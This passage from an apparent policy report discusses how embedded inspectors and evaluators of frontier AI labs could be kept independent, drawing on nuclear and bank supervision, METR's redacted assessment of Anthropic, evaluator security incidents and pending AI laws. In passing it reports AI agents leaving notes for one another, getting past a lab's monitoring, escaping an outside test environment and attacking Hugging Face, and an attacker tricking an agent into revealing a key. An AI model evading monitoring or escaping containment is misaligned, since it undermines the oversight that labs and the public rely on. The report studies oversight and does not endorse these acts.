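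The commissioners returned to the question in 1997 and asked their staff to weigh objectivity against experience. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, replied that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, but gave no measurements. On experience, he reported that the share of residents leaving the programme each year had doubled, from 11 per cent in 1994 to 22 per cent in 1997. Of the 17 who left the agency altogether in 1997, only one retired.

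The average resident below senior rank had been at the same plant for 1.36 years, down from 1.79 in 1994. If everyone had stayed the full five years, the average would have been about two and a half. So the NRC's more pressing problem was that residents were leaving too early, and many of those at work were still learning their plants.

The seven-year posting began as a way to save money. The commissioners had already decided to suspend the five-year limit for two years as a trial of longer postings, and they expected this to save $1.75 million. The NRC had also started offering relocation bonuses of 10 to 25 per cent of salary. Callan promised to assess the effects of the longer postings, but his paper gives no evidence that inspectors start to lose their objectivity after seven years.

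### Who rotates at the bank regulators

The Fed moves the managers of its large-bank teams every five years, according to GAO. The OCC also limits the examiner in charge of each large bank to five years, and the team leaders below to ten. But GAO found that a leader who had spent ten years on a bank's lending could spend another ten on its asset management, because the OCC counted the change of subject as a rotation.

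In 2018 the OCC's rotation policy covered only 23 per cent of the staff in its large-bank division. The others belonged to a union whose agreement with the OCC did not include rotation. Even so, the OCC used just two indicators to assess its risk of capture: compliance with the rotation policy and the tone of its press coverage.

The third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. Its examiners-in-charge have to rotate, but GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the case managers for its largest and most complex banks did not have to, while the Fed and the OCC rotated people in similar roles every five years. Case managers review examiners' reports, help plan each bank's supervision and coordinate all communication with the bank.

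Examiners at two banks told GAO that case managers had shown bias, for example by holding informal, possibly inappropriate meetings with the bank. The FDIC objected that case managers work in regional offices, visit banks only occasionally and protect against capture by checking the examiners' work. It also said the other two agencies had no equivalent post. GAO kept its recommendation but limited it to the largest banks.

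A case manager can undo the findings of a whole team, so one who has grown too close to a bank could do more harm than any single examiner. An AI regulator should therefore rotate its managers at headquarters as well as its staff at the lab, even though the FDIC had a point about distance and examiners may be quick to suspect bias in a manager who has changed their work.

The best evidence for rotation is that some examiners are consistently stricter than others. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that an examiner who is tough on one bank tends to be tough on the next. A bank that keeps the same lenient examiner for ten years is therefore supervised leniently throughout, even if it has not captured the examiner. Research on federal and state examiners taking turns also shows that a different examiner often reaches a different result. None of these studies shows that examiners become more lenient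 the longer they stay, which is the main assumption behind rotation.

### How long an AI posting should last

Suppose a posting lasts T years and an inspector needs L years to learn the company. The share of the posting in which she is fully useful is

(T − L) / T

A seven-year posting with one year of learning leaves 86 per cent of the posting after the learning period. A two-year posting with six months of learning leaves 75 per cent. If learning takes two years, as some nuclear residents said, the NRC's original three-year posting leaves only 33 per cent.

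This formula always favours a longer posting, because it leaves out the reason for rotating anyone. To include it, suppose that for every year the inspector spends at the company, her usefulness falls by a fraction c as she grows too comfortable there. Her average usefulness over the posting is then

(T − L) / T − c(T² − L²) / 2T

and the best length for the posting is √(2L/c − L²).

With one year of learning and a loss of 4 per cent a year, the best posting lasts seven years. The 4 per cent is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. Average usefulness is 72 per cent for a seven-year posting, 70 per cent for five years and 61 per cent for three. On these assumptions, a five-year limit would reduce average usefulness only slightly, while a three-year limit would reduce it by 11 percentage points.

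An AI inspector should probably change postings sooner. If she can learn how a lab works in six months, the best length for a posting falls to about five years. If she also becomes 10 per cent less useful each year, perhaps because she admires the lab's researchers and shares their friends, it falls to about three years.

Rotation also loses less expertise when the technology changes fast. In the extreme case, a lab changes so much every year that even an experienced inspector needs six months to catch up. She is then fully useful half the time however long she stays, and a newcomer would do just as well. In practice, experienced inspectors would keep some advantage, because they would still know which engineers to ask and where the lab keeps its records.

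The bigger difficulty with rotating AI inspectors is that there are only about five frontier labs, whereas a nuclear inspector who leaves one plant has 53 others to go to. Each move would take an AI inspector to a direct competitor of the last lab, whose secrets she would still know. Researchers move between labs too, so she might find former contacts already there. Rotation also cannot do much to stop her from adopting an outlook that all five labs share.

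One solution is for inspectors to alternate between postings at a lab and spells in the regulator's own office. The office would then have staff with recent knowledge of a lab, which was one of the NRC's aims when it restored the five-year limit in 1988. Many American labs are near San Francisco, so inspectors could often change labs without moving house. The regulator should also avoid replacing both of a lab's inspectors at once, because the Fed handled the change of examiners at Silicon Valley Bank badly.

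In 1983, GAO suggested a cheaper option, which was to send residents to another plant for about two weeks at a time. Most of the 21 residents it interviewed liked the idea. One pointed out that inspectors have to judge whether a plant is clean enough, and that seeing other plants helps them do so. An inspector at an AI lab needs similar comparisons to judge almost everything she sees.

### Shares, friends and the next job

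A ban on owning shares removes an obvious reason to favour a company. OCC staff may not own shares in any commercial bank without a waiver, and anyone who gets a waiver may not work on matters involving that bank. The OCC also bars examiners from examining a bank for two years if they used to work there, and from examining any part of its parent company if their spouse works there.

These rules depend on someone checking compliance. GAO found that OCC supervisors were not required to check for conflicts when assembling a team and relied on employees to disclose them. The Fed's scheduling software warns staff of conflicts automatically. The OCC rejected a compulsory check because it might weaken employees' sense of personal responsibility, which seems a poor reason not to require a database search.

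There is no direct evidence that banning staff from owning shares makes supervision stricter, but the conflict of interest is so plain that a regulator hardly needs any. The main drawback is that a ban would make recruitment harder, because an AI regulator would have to cover shares in every lab, and probably in companies that own large stakes in them.

Limits on social contact are harder to set. The NRC once suspended an inspector for 30 days without pay, and barred him from a company's plant, for accepting free show tickets from one of its employees. He worked from a regional office, so he probably saw less of the company than any resident inspector did. A ban on gifts is easy to justify, but banning friendly conversation would also stop inspectors from hearing things that nobody would put in writing.

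Regulators can record contacts so that colleagues can see who met whom and what they discussed. GAO recommended this to the OCC after finding that examiners' files mentioned meetings with banks but gave no details of the discussions. The OCC replied that keeping such records would take a lot of time and might not improve supervision. At an AI lab, inspectors could log only the conversations that affect a finding, and not casual ones.

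Cooling-off periods are meant to keep the hope of a future job from influencing regulators. Under US law, an examiner who has led the oversight of a bank for at least two of her last 12 months in government cannot take pay from that bank for a year after she leaves. This ban covers few people. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) found that it applied to only four of the senior examiners who left the FDIC over two and a half years. Other highly paid officials may join a bank immediately, as long as they don't lobby their old agency for a year.

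The OCC also reviews the work of examiners who leave for banks they have recently examined. A colleague who covers another bank checks whether their decisions were unduly favourable. Between 2015 and 2017, 86 employees told the OCC they were leaving for banks or similar companies, and 59 of them had heard about the job through personal connections or from the bank's officials. The OCC carried out 16 of these reviews, and one found a possible ethics violation. GAO identified three other departures that should have led to a review but did not. The FDIC had a similar policy but no system for asking departing examiners where they were going.

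A study cited by GAO (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted lower-quality patents to clients of law firms in the regions where the examiners later went to work. This is better evidence that job prospects can bias officials than anything in the research on bank examiners' careers, but it doesn't test whether a cooling-off period helps. A ban on joining the companies that applied for patents would not have prevented this bias, because the examiners favoured clients of possible employers. An AI official might similarly hope to work for a lab's consultants or investors.

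A one-year ban may be too short for AI. In the earlier example, the embedded official's expected gain from leniency was $60,000 and her expected loss was $25,000. If the lab job's extra pay is spread evenly over three years, a ban that costs her one year of it cuts the expected gain to $40,000, so leniency still pays. A ban that costs her two years cuts the gain to $20,000, which is less than the expected loss.

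This supports Wills's preference for a ban of several years, but a long ban would be hard on the people a regulator most needs. After two years away from frontier models, a researcher's expertise may be largely out of date. The regulator could pay her during the ban, or apply it only to labs she has overseen. Without a concession of this kind, many good candidates would never join.

### Taking decisions away from the lab

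A company gains less by winning over an inspector if somebody else makes the final decision. At the Fed, a committee of officials from Washington and several regional banks has the final say on the largest firms' ratings. This helps protect against influence through both friendship and job offers, because the company would have to win over many people who rarely deal with it.

The committee can also suppress a valid finding, as Segarra's experience examining Goldman Sachs suggests. The FDIC did not require managers to meet the whole examination team before changing the team's conclusions. One examiner-in-charge told GAO that they learned of deleted findings only when they saw the final report as it went to the bank. An AI regulator should let a committee overrule an inspector, but only after the committee has heard from the inspector in person.

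Moving the whole team off-site is a stronger version of the same idea. The OCC had begun doing this but changed its mind in 2017, when its head called the move impractical. Research on distance suggests that off-site examiners learn somewhat less about a bank, and there is no comparable evidence that they are more independent. It therefore seems better to keep inspectors on-site and have staff elsewhere make the decisions.

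Comparing several firms on the same question helps protect against inspectors adopting a company's outlook and against the company choosing what information they see. An inspector at OpenAI in June 2026 might have accepted that some tests ran without monitoring. If inspectors had asked every lab for a list of its unmonitored tests, a much longer list from one lab would have been hard to dismiss. Comparison leaves inspectors less time for the problems particular to each lab, and it does not help if all the labs have the same bad practice.

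Recording dissent protects inspectors from their own managers. After internal reviews criticised its regional banks, the Fed told its large-bank teams to include a slide on disagreements in their annual presentations to the committee. One regional bank now sends a note-taker to the meetings where staff discuss findings. In 2017 the Fed launched a system-wide programme for staff to raise differing views. In interviews with GAO that year, staff in New York still said that the head of each team largely determined whether people felt able to speak up.

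The OCC required teams to delete drafts of important documents. GAO wanted it to keep them, along with a record of how teams reached major decisions. The OCC replied that this would take examiners' time away from supervision. It would, but without the drafts nobody can later tell whether a manager softened a finding or corrected a mistake. A devil's advocate is easier to ignore, because everyone knows that person has to object.

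Peer review can reveal an outlook that a whole agency shares. In 2013 international reviewers questioned the OCC's stated goal of helping national banks "compete effectively" with other financial companies, and the OCC changed it. CAISI would be a good candidate for a similar review because it is the AI industry's main point of contact in government. But an agency can ignore its reviewers. The OCC disagreed with five of the nine recommendations GAO made in 2019.

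Having agencies with overlapping responsibilities is better supported by evidence than most of these methods. Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners at the same banks, so a bank that had won over its state supervisor would still have faced a tougher federal one. The British and American institutes could do something similar by testing the same model separately and comparing results before either talks to the lab.

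### Which protections suit which staff

These methods mostly come from regulators with permanent staff and a legal right of entry. The table shows how they might work for other people who oversee labs.

| Protection | Evidence that it improves oversight | Lab employee on secondment | Evaluation institute staff | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Different examiners reach different results; no evidence on the best length | Little use, as the loan is already short | Easy: change the lab each tester leads on | Hard for a small organisation |
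| Share ban | Plausible only | Clashes with unvested shares | Good fit | Good fit, if it includes managers |
| Limits on contact | Plausible only | Impossible with her own employer | Log important conversations | Disclose friendships and keep close friends apart |
| Cooling-off period | Job prospects swayed patent examiners; no test of the ban itself | Defeats the purpose, as she has to return | Good fit, especially with pay | Possible by contract, but costly for recruitment |
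| Committee decision | Plausible only | Good fit: she advises and others decide | Good fit | Good fit, if members have no ties to the lab |
| Comparing labs | Plausible only | Would show her competitors' secrets | Best fit, as institutes test several labs' models | Needs every lab's consent |
| Recorded dissent | Plausible only | Useful if others can see her advice | Good fit | Good fit, ideally in the published report |
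| Peer review | Plausible only | Someone without lab ties can check her work | Another country's institute could do it | Another evaluator could, with the unredacted evidence |

For staff seconded from a lab, recusal and a committee are the main protections left, because the secondment itself creates the conflict of interest. Almost all the protections on the list can apply to institute staff, because their employer decides who tests which model and can compare labs without asking inspectors to move.

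Independent evaluators could go beyond the conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols. METR could ask another organisation to check its most important judgements about Anthropic, and choose people who have no friends at the company. These protections would not stop a lab from ending an evaluator's access.

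## What embedded staff may disclose, and what stays confidential

A company usually shows outsiders more if they promise to keep it secret. Managers who expect their answers to be published prepare them with lawyers, and engineers stop mentioning problems they don't yet understand. But secrecy also protects the overseers, because nobody else can tell whether they asked hard questions or dropped a finding to avoid an argument. The public knows what the New York Fed's team said about Goldman Sachs in private only because Carmen Segarra secretly recorded their conversations.

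### Open reports on reactors, secret reports on banks

The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports. Each report names the plant, describes each finding and gives its grade. The agency withholds some information, including plant security details, trade secrets and the names of workers who complain. A company can ask the NRC to withhold information, but the NRC decides.

Published inspection reports let outsiders who read them judge both the plant and its inspectors. The Davis-Besse inspectors discussed the leak in five reports in 1999, but no outsider seems to have realised what it meant. The reports were more useful after workers found the cavity, because critics could then see what the inspectors had known and when.

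Publication probably makes companies less candid. The nuclear industry also has a second, private system of inspection. After the Three Mile Island accident, plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to evaluate each site and keeps the results confidential. The institute gave some of its reports to the NRC on condition that the agency not release them. A campaign group sued for the reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC. The court was partly concerned that companies might stop volunteering information if the government could not keep it confidential. CAISI similarly relies on labs to volunteer their unreleased models.

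Bank supervisors keep much more secret. Their examination reports, ratings and ordinary demands for correction are "confidential supervisory information". This information belongs to the regulator, so even the bank generally needs permission to show it to investors or journalists. The law also lets a bank share its lawyers' confidential advice with its supervisor without losing the right to withhold that advice from an opponent in court.

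Regulators do publish most formal enforcement orders, but these are rare compared with confidential demands.

There are two main arguments for this secrecy. One is that supervision depends on frequent informal conversation, so banks must feel free to admit problems and examiners to criticise them. The other is that publishing bad news can cause a bank run. If the Fed had published its unresolved demands to Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, depositors might have fled sooner. But because it didn't, nobody outside the Fed and the bank could ask why the problems were taking so long to fix.

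Confidentiality rules in bank supervision need penalties to work. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman Sachs obtained confidential documents from a former colleague still at the Fed. Both men later pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid $50 million to New York State and $36.3 million to the Fed.

The argument about candour applies to AI labs too, but the one about bank runs doesn't, because labs have no depositors. Labs also hold technical details that could help attackers or competitors. An AI regulator could follow the NRC by publishing its findings and withholding only those details. It would matter a great deal who decided what to withhold. The NRC and the Fed make that decision themselves, but when independent evaluators work inside a lab, the lab usually makes it.

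### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows that a lab may reveal far more to an evaluator than the public may learn. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

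METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It also saw forecasts for a future model and test scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to use the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

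Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applied only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. The team said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

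The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. These scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

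In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

The public learned something new from METR's assessment, even after the redactions. The scores for internal models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could have argued this.

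But METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but nobody outside the two organisations can check. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

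Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. An estimate of which new algorithms worked, for example, could save a competitor months of experiments. This is a commercial reason for confidentiality, but it is also a safety reason for anyone who agrees with Amodei that AI is advancing too quickly.

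Many people heard only the headline figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the claim that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the opening omits the qualification about well-specified tasks.

### Almost twice as fast, in private

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with the company's private writing. In a report on the risks from its models, published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

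METR read the private version. According to Brinsa, that version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

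Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, so this doesn't show that the company lied. But Anthropic didn't say how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was, so a reader could reasonably have taken the statement to mean 1.3.

The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

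Only an evaluator with access to the private version could have found this discrepancy. Anthropic could have redacted it but evidently chose not to, which counts in the company's favour.

### A right to say that something is missing

Anthropic could redact METR's assessment, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

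These statements let readers compare assessments. METR said of its early 2026 pilot with four companies that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. The warning in the November assessment is therefore more than routine caution.

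Disclosing redactions makes it harder for a company to leave a false impression. Apollo Research's right to report when OpenAI won't confirm what an employee said has the same effect. If a lab removes the three worst of ten results from a report without saying so, readers see seven mild results and assume there were no others. A notice lets readers know that important results are missing, so a parliamentary committee knows to ask for them. But readers still can't tell whether the missing results were alarming or merely useful to competitors.

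A notice about redactions also covers only what the evaluator saw and wanted to publish. Halfway through METR's assessment, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact, but it disclosed the cancellation anyway. Access agreements should explicitly protect this kind of disclosure, because a lab that expects an embarrassing result could otherwise avoid it by stopping the work early.

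A company can also leave sensitive evidence out of its report from the start. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders could not see. METR did not assess whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

METR also acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Evaluators most need the right to disclose when a notice would embarrass a lab, but they may lose their next assessment if they use it. A regulator could protect evaluators by making such notices compulsory, so that no lab could blame an evaluator for including one.

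### Does the public need the evidence?

Six weeks before METR published its assessment, its staff member Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Giving her own views, she says that little is known about how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. She therefore thinks evaluators should work like scientists, producing evidence that others can interpret for themselves. Outsiders would have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had judged every difficult question correctly.

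Cotra expects three benefits. Labs would learn from each other's safety work, which is legally and socially difficult to share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than the labs' staff from moving fast, could help set standards. The public could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a lab to choose a friendly one and present its approval as proof of safety.

She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that evaluators have limited time. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not include its prompts or code, but she considers it fairly successful by this standard. She thinks a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she can, which is not true of the November assessment.

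The best reply is that a lab would not have shown METR so much if METR had been free to publish it all, so the alternative to the redacted assessment was a shallower one, or none. Mowshowitz roughly agrees. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report. Anthropic likewise presents deep access for evaluators as a substitute for publishing information it considers too sensitive.

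This reply is persuasive about an arrangement that Anthropic can end whenever it likes, but less so about what the law should require, because a regulator with a right to the information would not have to promise secrecy to get it. It also doesn't address Cotra's point about judging the evaluators. METR's staff had to interpret ambiguous evidence, and a less skilled evaluator, or one more sympathetic to the company, could have used the same access to reach a different answer.

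Cotra's argument is much stronger for evidence of safety failures than for evidence about research methods. A description of how agents got past a lab's monitoring helps other labs protect themselves, and the lab can publish it once it has fixed the weakness. An estimate of which research methods are working best mostly helps competitors build stronger models. The November assessment dealt mainly with research methods, so it is a hard case for her argument, but a lab should not be able to use it to justify hiding its safety failures.

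Two compromises would give outsiders more to check without helping competitors much. A lab could agree to release redacted evidence after a fixed delay, perhaps a year, when most of its commercial value would be gone. That would be too late to affect decisions about the models assessed, but it would show whether the evaluator's judgement had been sound. The lab could also show the unredacted version to a few people uninvolved in the assessment who promised to keep it confidential. Liam Byrne has asked Anthropic to do this for his parliamentary committee, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to use its power to demand the full report.

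### What employees may tell an evaluator

Embedded staff learn a lot from conversation, but the employees they talk to have their own duties of confidentiality. OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers deny the accusation.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and it can't let each employee decide alone which outsiders may hear them. But METR works with OpenAI, and an engineer may not know which subjects the company has agreed to discuss with it. If she could be fired for a mistake, she will probably say nothing.

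Whistleblower law would give her limited protection. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from punishing employees for certain reports, but it covers only those whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger linked to a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with the power to deal with the problem. The law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among those who can receive these reports.

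Federal trade secret law has a similar gap. It protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not people who disclose one to a nonprofit evaluator.

An OpenAI engineer who, in May 2026, saw the first note that one agent left for others would have had trouble meeting these conditions. The note was odd, but she would have struggled to call it evidence of a substantial danger, and it didn't clearly break any law. If she had mentioned it to someone from METR over lunch, SB 53 would probably not have protected her. This is a serious weakness, because evaluators may learn most from small oddities that nobody yet understands.

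Nuclear workers are better protected. Federal law bars retaliation against them for raising safety concerns with the NRC, even if they can't show that a catastrophe is likely. An AI law could extend similar protection to conversations with embedded evaluators, as long as the evaluators had agreed to keep trade secrets confidential. A lab could also do this without a new law by telling its staff in writing that they may discuss any safety matter with the evaluators. The evaluators, rather than each engineer, would then be responsible for keeping the information inside the lab.

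### Everyone with access is a target

Each outsider who can see a lab's secrets is another person thieves can target. Suppose each evaluator has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an attacker in, an invented figure. The yearly chance that at least one evaluator does so is then about 6 per cent for a team of six, and about 26 per cent for 30 evaluators spread across five labs. Six more people might add little to the risk at a lab that already trusts hundreds of employees with the same secrets. But the risk is larger if the evaluators copy material to their own organisation, which may have weaker defences and hold several labs' secrets at once.

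METR's two security incidents in 2026 show how this can happen. METR (2026) reports that in March one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server. A flaw in the software, which the researcher had built with AI, silently switched off the login. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its key to the company's models, and used the key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits.

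METR was slow to notice partly because the credits were free, with no bill to check and no spending limit, and because its staff were used to heavy traffic and strange error messages. The damage was limited because the key worked only on public models and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

The second incident came closer to exposing the labs' secrets. In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but some output from more sensitive models had ended up in it. METR took the service down when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the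 flaw, which an independent researcher eventually reported. The hackers had probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had reached the data.

METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and increased its monitoring. It already limited what its people could know, and in February METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces leaks, but fewer colleagues can check the researchers' conclusions.

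Outside testing can endanger other people as well as the lab. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three break-ins by the company's models to a mistake in the setup of an outside evaluator's test environment. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and the mistake let them reach the internet. OpenAI responded to incidents in outside testing by reviewing how testers isolate models, handle passwords and decide when to stop.

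All this supports keeping the most sensitive work on the lab's premises. Evaluators can read transcripts and test models on the lab's machines, then leave with only their notes and an approved report. The lab has only one site to secure and doesn't have to rely on the security of the evaluators' servers. OpenAI's placements use this kind of secure environment.

If the evaluators work on the lab's computers, the company could see which files they open and which words they search for. It could work out what they suspect before they have found anything, and prepare a defence or quietly fix the problem. The evaluators may also lose the evidence if the lab ends the placement. An access agreement could bar managers from seeing the evaluators' searches, except to investigate a security breach, and require the lab to preserve everything the evaluators relied on. A copy of any evidence that might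 show serious wrongdoing should go to somebody the lab doesn't control. A government institute with classified computer systems would be a safer place for it than a small nonprofit's office.

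## Legal authority to enter, to obtain information and to intervene

Evaluators currently see only what an American lab agrees to show them. To act without the lab's consent, a regulator would need three legal powers: to enter the lab and stay there, to compel the company to hand over information, and to delay or stop an activity. A law can grant one of these without the others.

In June 2026 the US government intervened to restrict Anthropic's models, although it had little power to enter the company or obtain information from it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of export control law. Anthropic responded by blocking the models for everyone, according to the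 Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Commerce Department had in effect taken Anthropic's newest models off the market without any general right to inspect how the company built or tested them. METR's six-person team at Anthropic has the opposite problem, because it can see almost everything but has no power to intervene.

Nuclear and bank regulators have all three powers, although the staff on site rarely issue the orders themselves.

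### What European and state law allows now

The European Union has the strongest powers over frontier labs. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents from a company. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must provide access. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

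The Act does not let the Commission station anyone in a lab. It does give the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over products that a lab builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Under a separate EU regulation, those powers include unannounced visits. An inspector could check something specific during a visit, but would then have to leave. The Commission could also appoint an organisation such as METR as its expert. METR's access would then have legal backing for the first time, though only for the evaluation of a particular model.

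A bigger weakness is that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the models that attacked Hugging Face, so it could have argued that the Commission had no right to ask about them in May.

American state laws mainly require companies to write reports. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report incidents, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits, starting in 2028. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the audit requirement the law's main distinguishing feature. None of the three laws appears to let an official enter a lab, work there or halt a training run.

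A few states are trying private verifiers, organisations that check a company's safety practices with the state's approval. Connecticut has gone furthest, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Its pilot lets the consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. Virginia has told a commission to study the idea. The institute reports that a similar California bill, SB 813, failed this session, although in September the policy writer Anton Leicht listed California among the states that had adopted private verifiers. In Massachusetts, a proposal before the state senate would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Any staff these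 schemes put inside a lab would work for private organisations rather than a regulator.

### The bills before Congress

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main U.S. federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private verifiers. A company that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would have to retain a verifier for "ongoing assessment", including of models it used only internally.

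The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to systems and staff. A lab could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the verifier would have to report any serious limit on its access. The verifier would send its findings to the government and the lab at the same time, at least every six months. The lab could redact the public version, but the Under Secretary could see the full report and would settle disputes over redactions. American officials would therefore not face the refusal that Anthropic gave Liam Byrne's committee.

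This bill would not place government officials in labs, but a verifier's staff might well be based there, since their assessment would be continuous and the law would guarantee their access.

A separate power in the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The company could demand an expedited hearing and then go to court. Fines for disobeying an order could reach $10 million a day.

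The Hugging Face case shows that, even with these powers, the government would not learn of incidents that developers fail to recognise. Under the bill, a developer would have to report losing control of a model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If the OpenAI team that noticed an agent on the internet in late May had recognised this as a loss of control, the government could have heard about it more than a month before the attack.

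But the commerce secretary could not have ordered OpenAI to pause, because that power is limited to catastrophic risks, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Agents leaving notes for each other fell far short of that threshold. The verifier could have recommended a pause. The bill would not fine a company simply for ignoring a recommendation, though the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory. Bank supervisors spend most of their time on problems of this kind, which are worth fixing but are not emergencies.

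The verifiers' assessments might also not begin until 18 months after the bill passed. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest labs would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one was licensed.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make it harder to stop a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and that no other agency or official could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and meet the same thresholds for deaths and damage as in the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to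 consider how blocking the model would harm the company and its users. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them.

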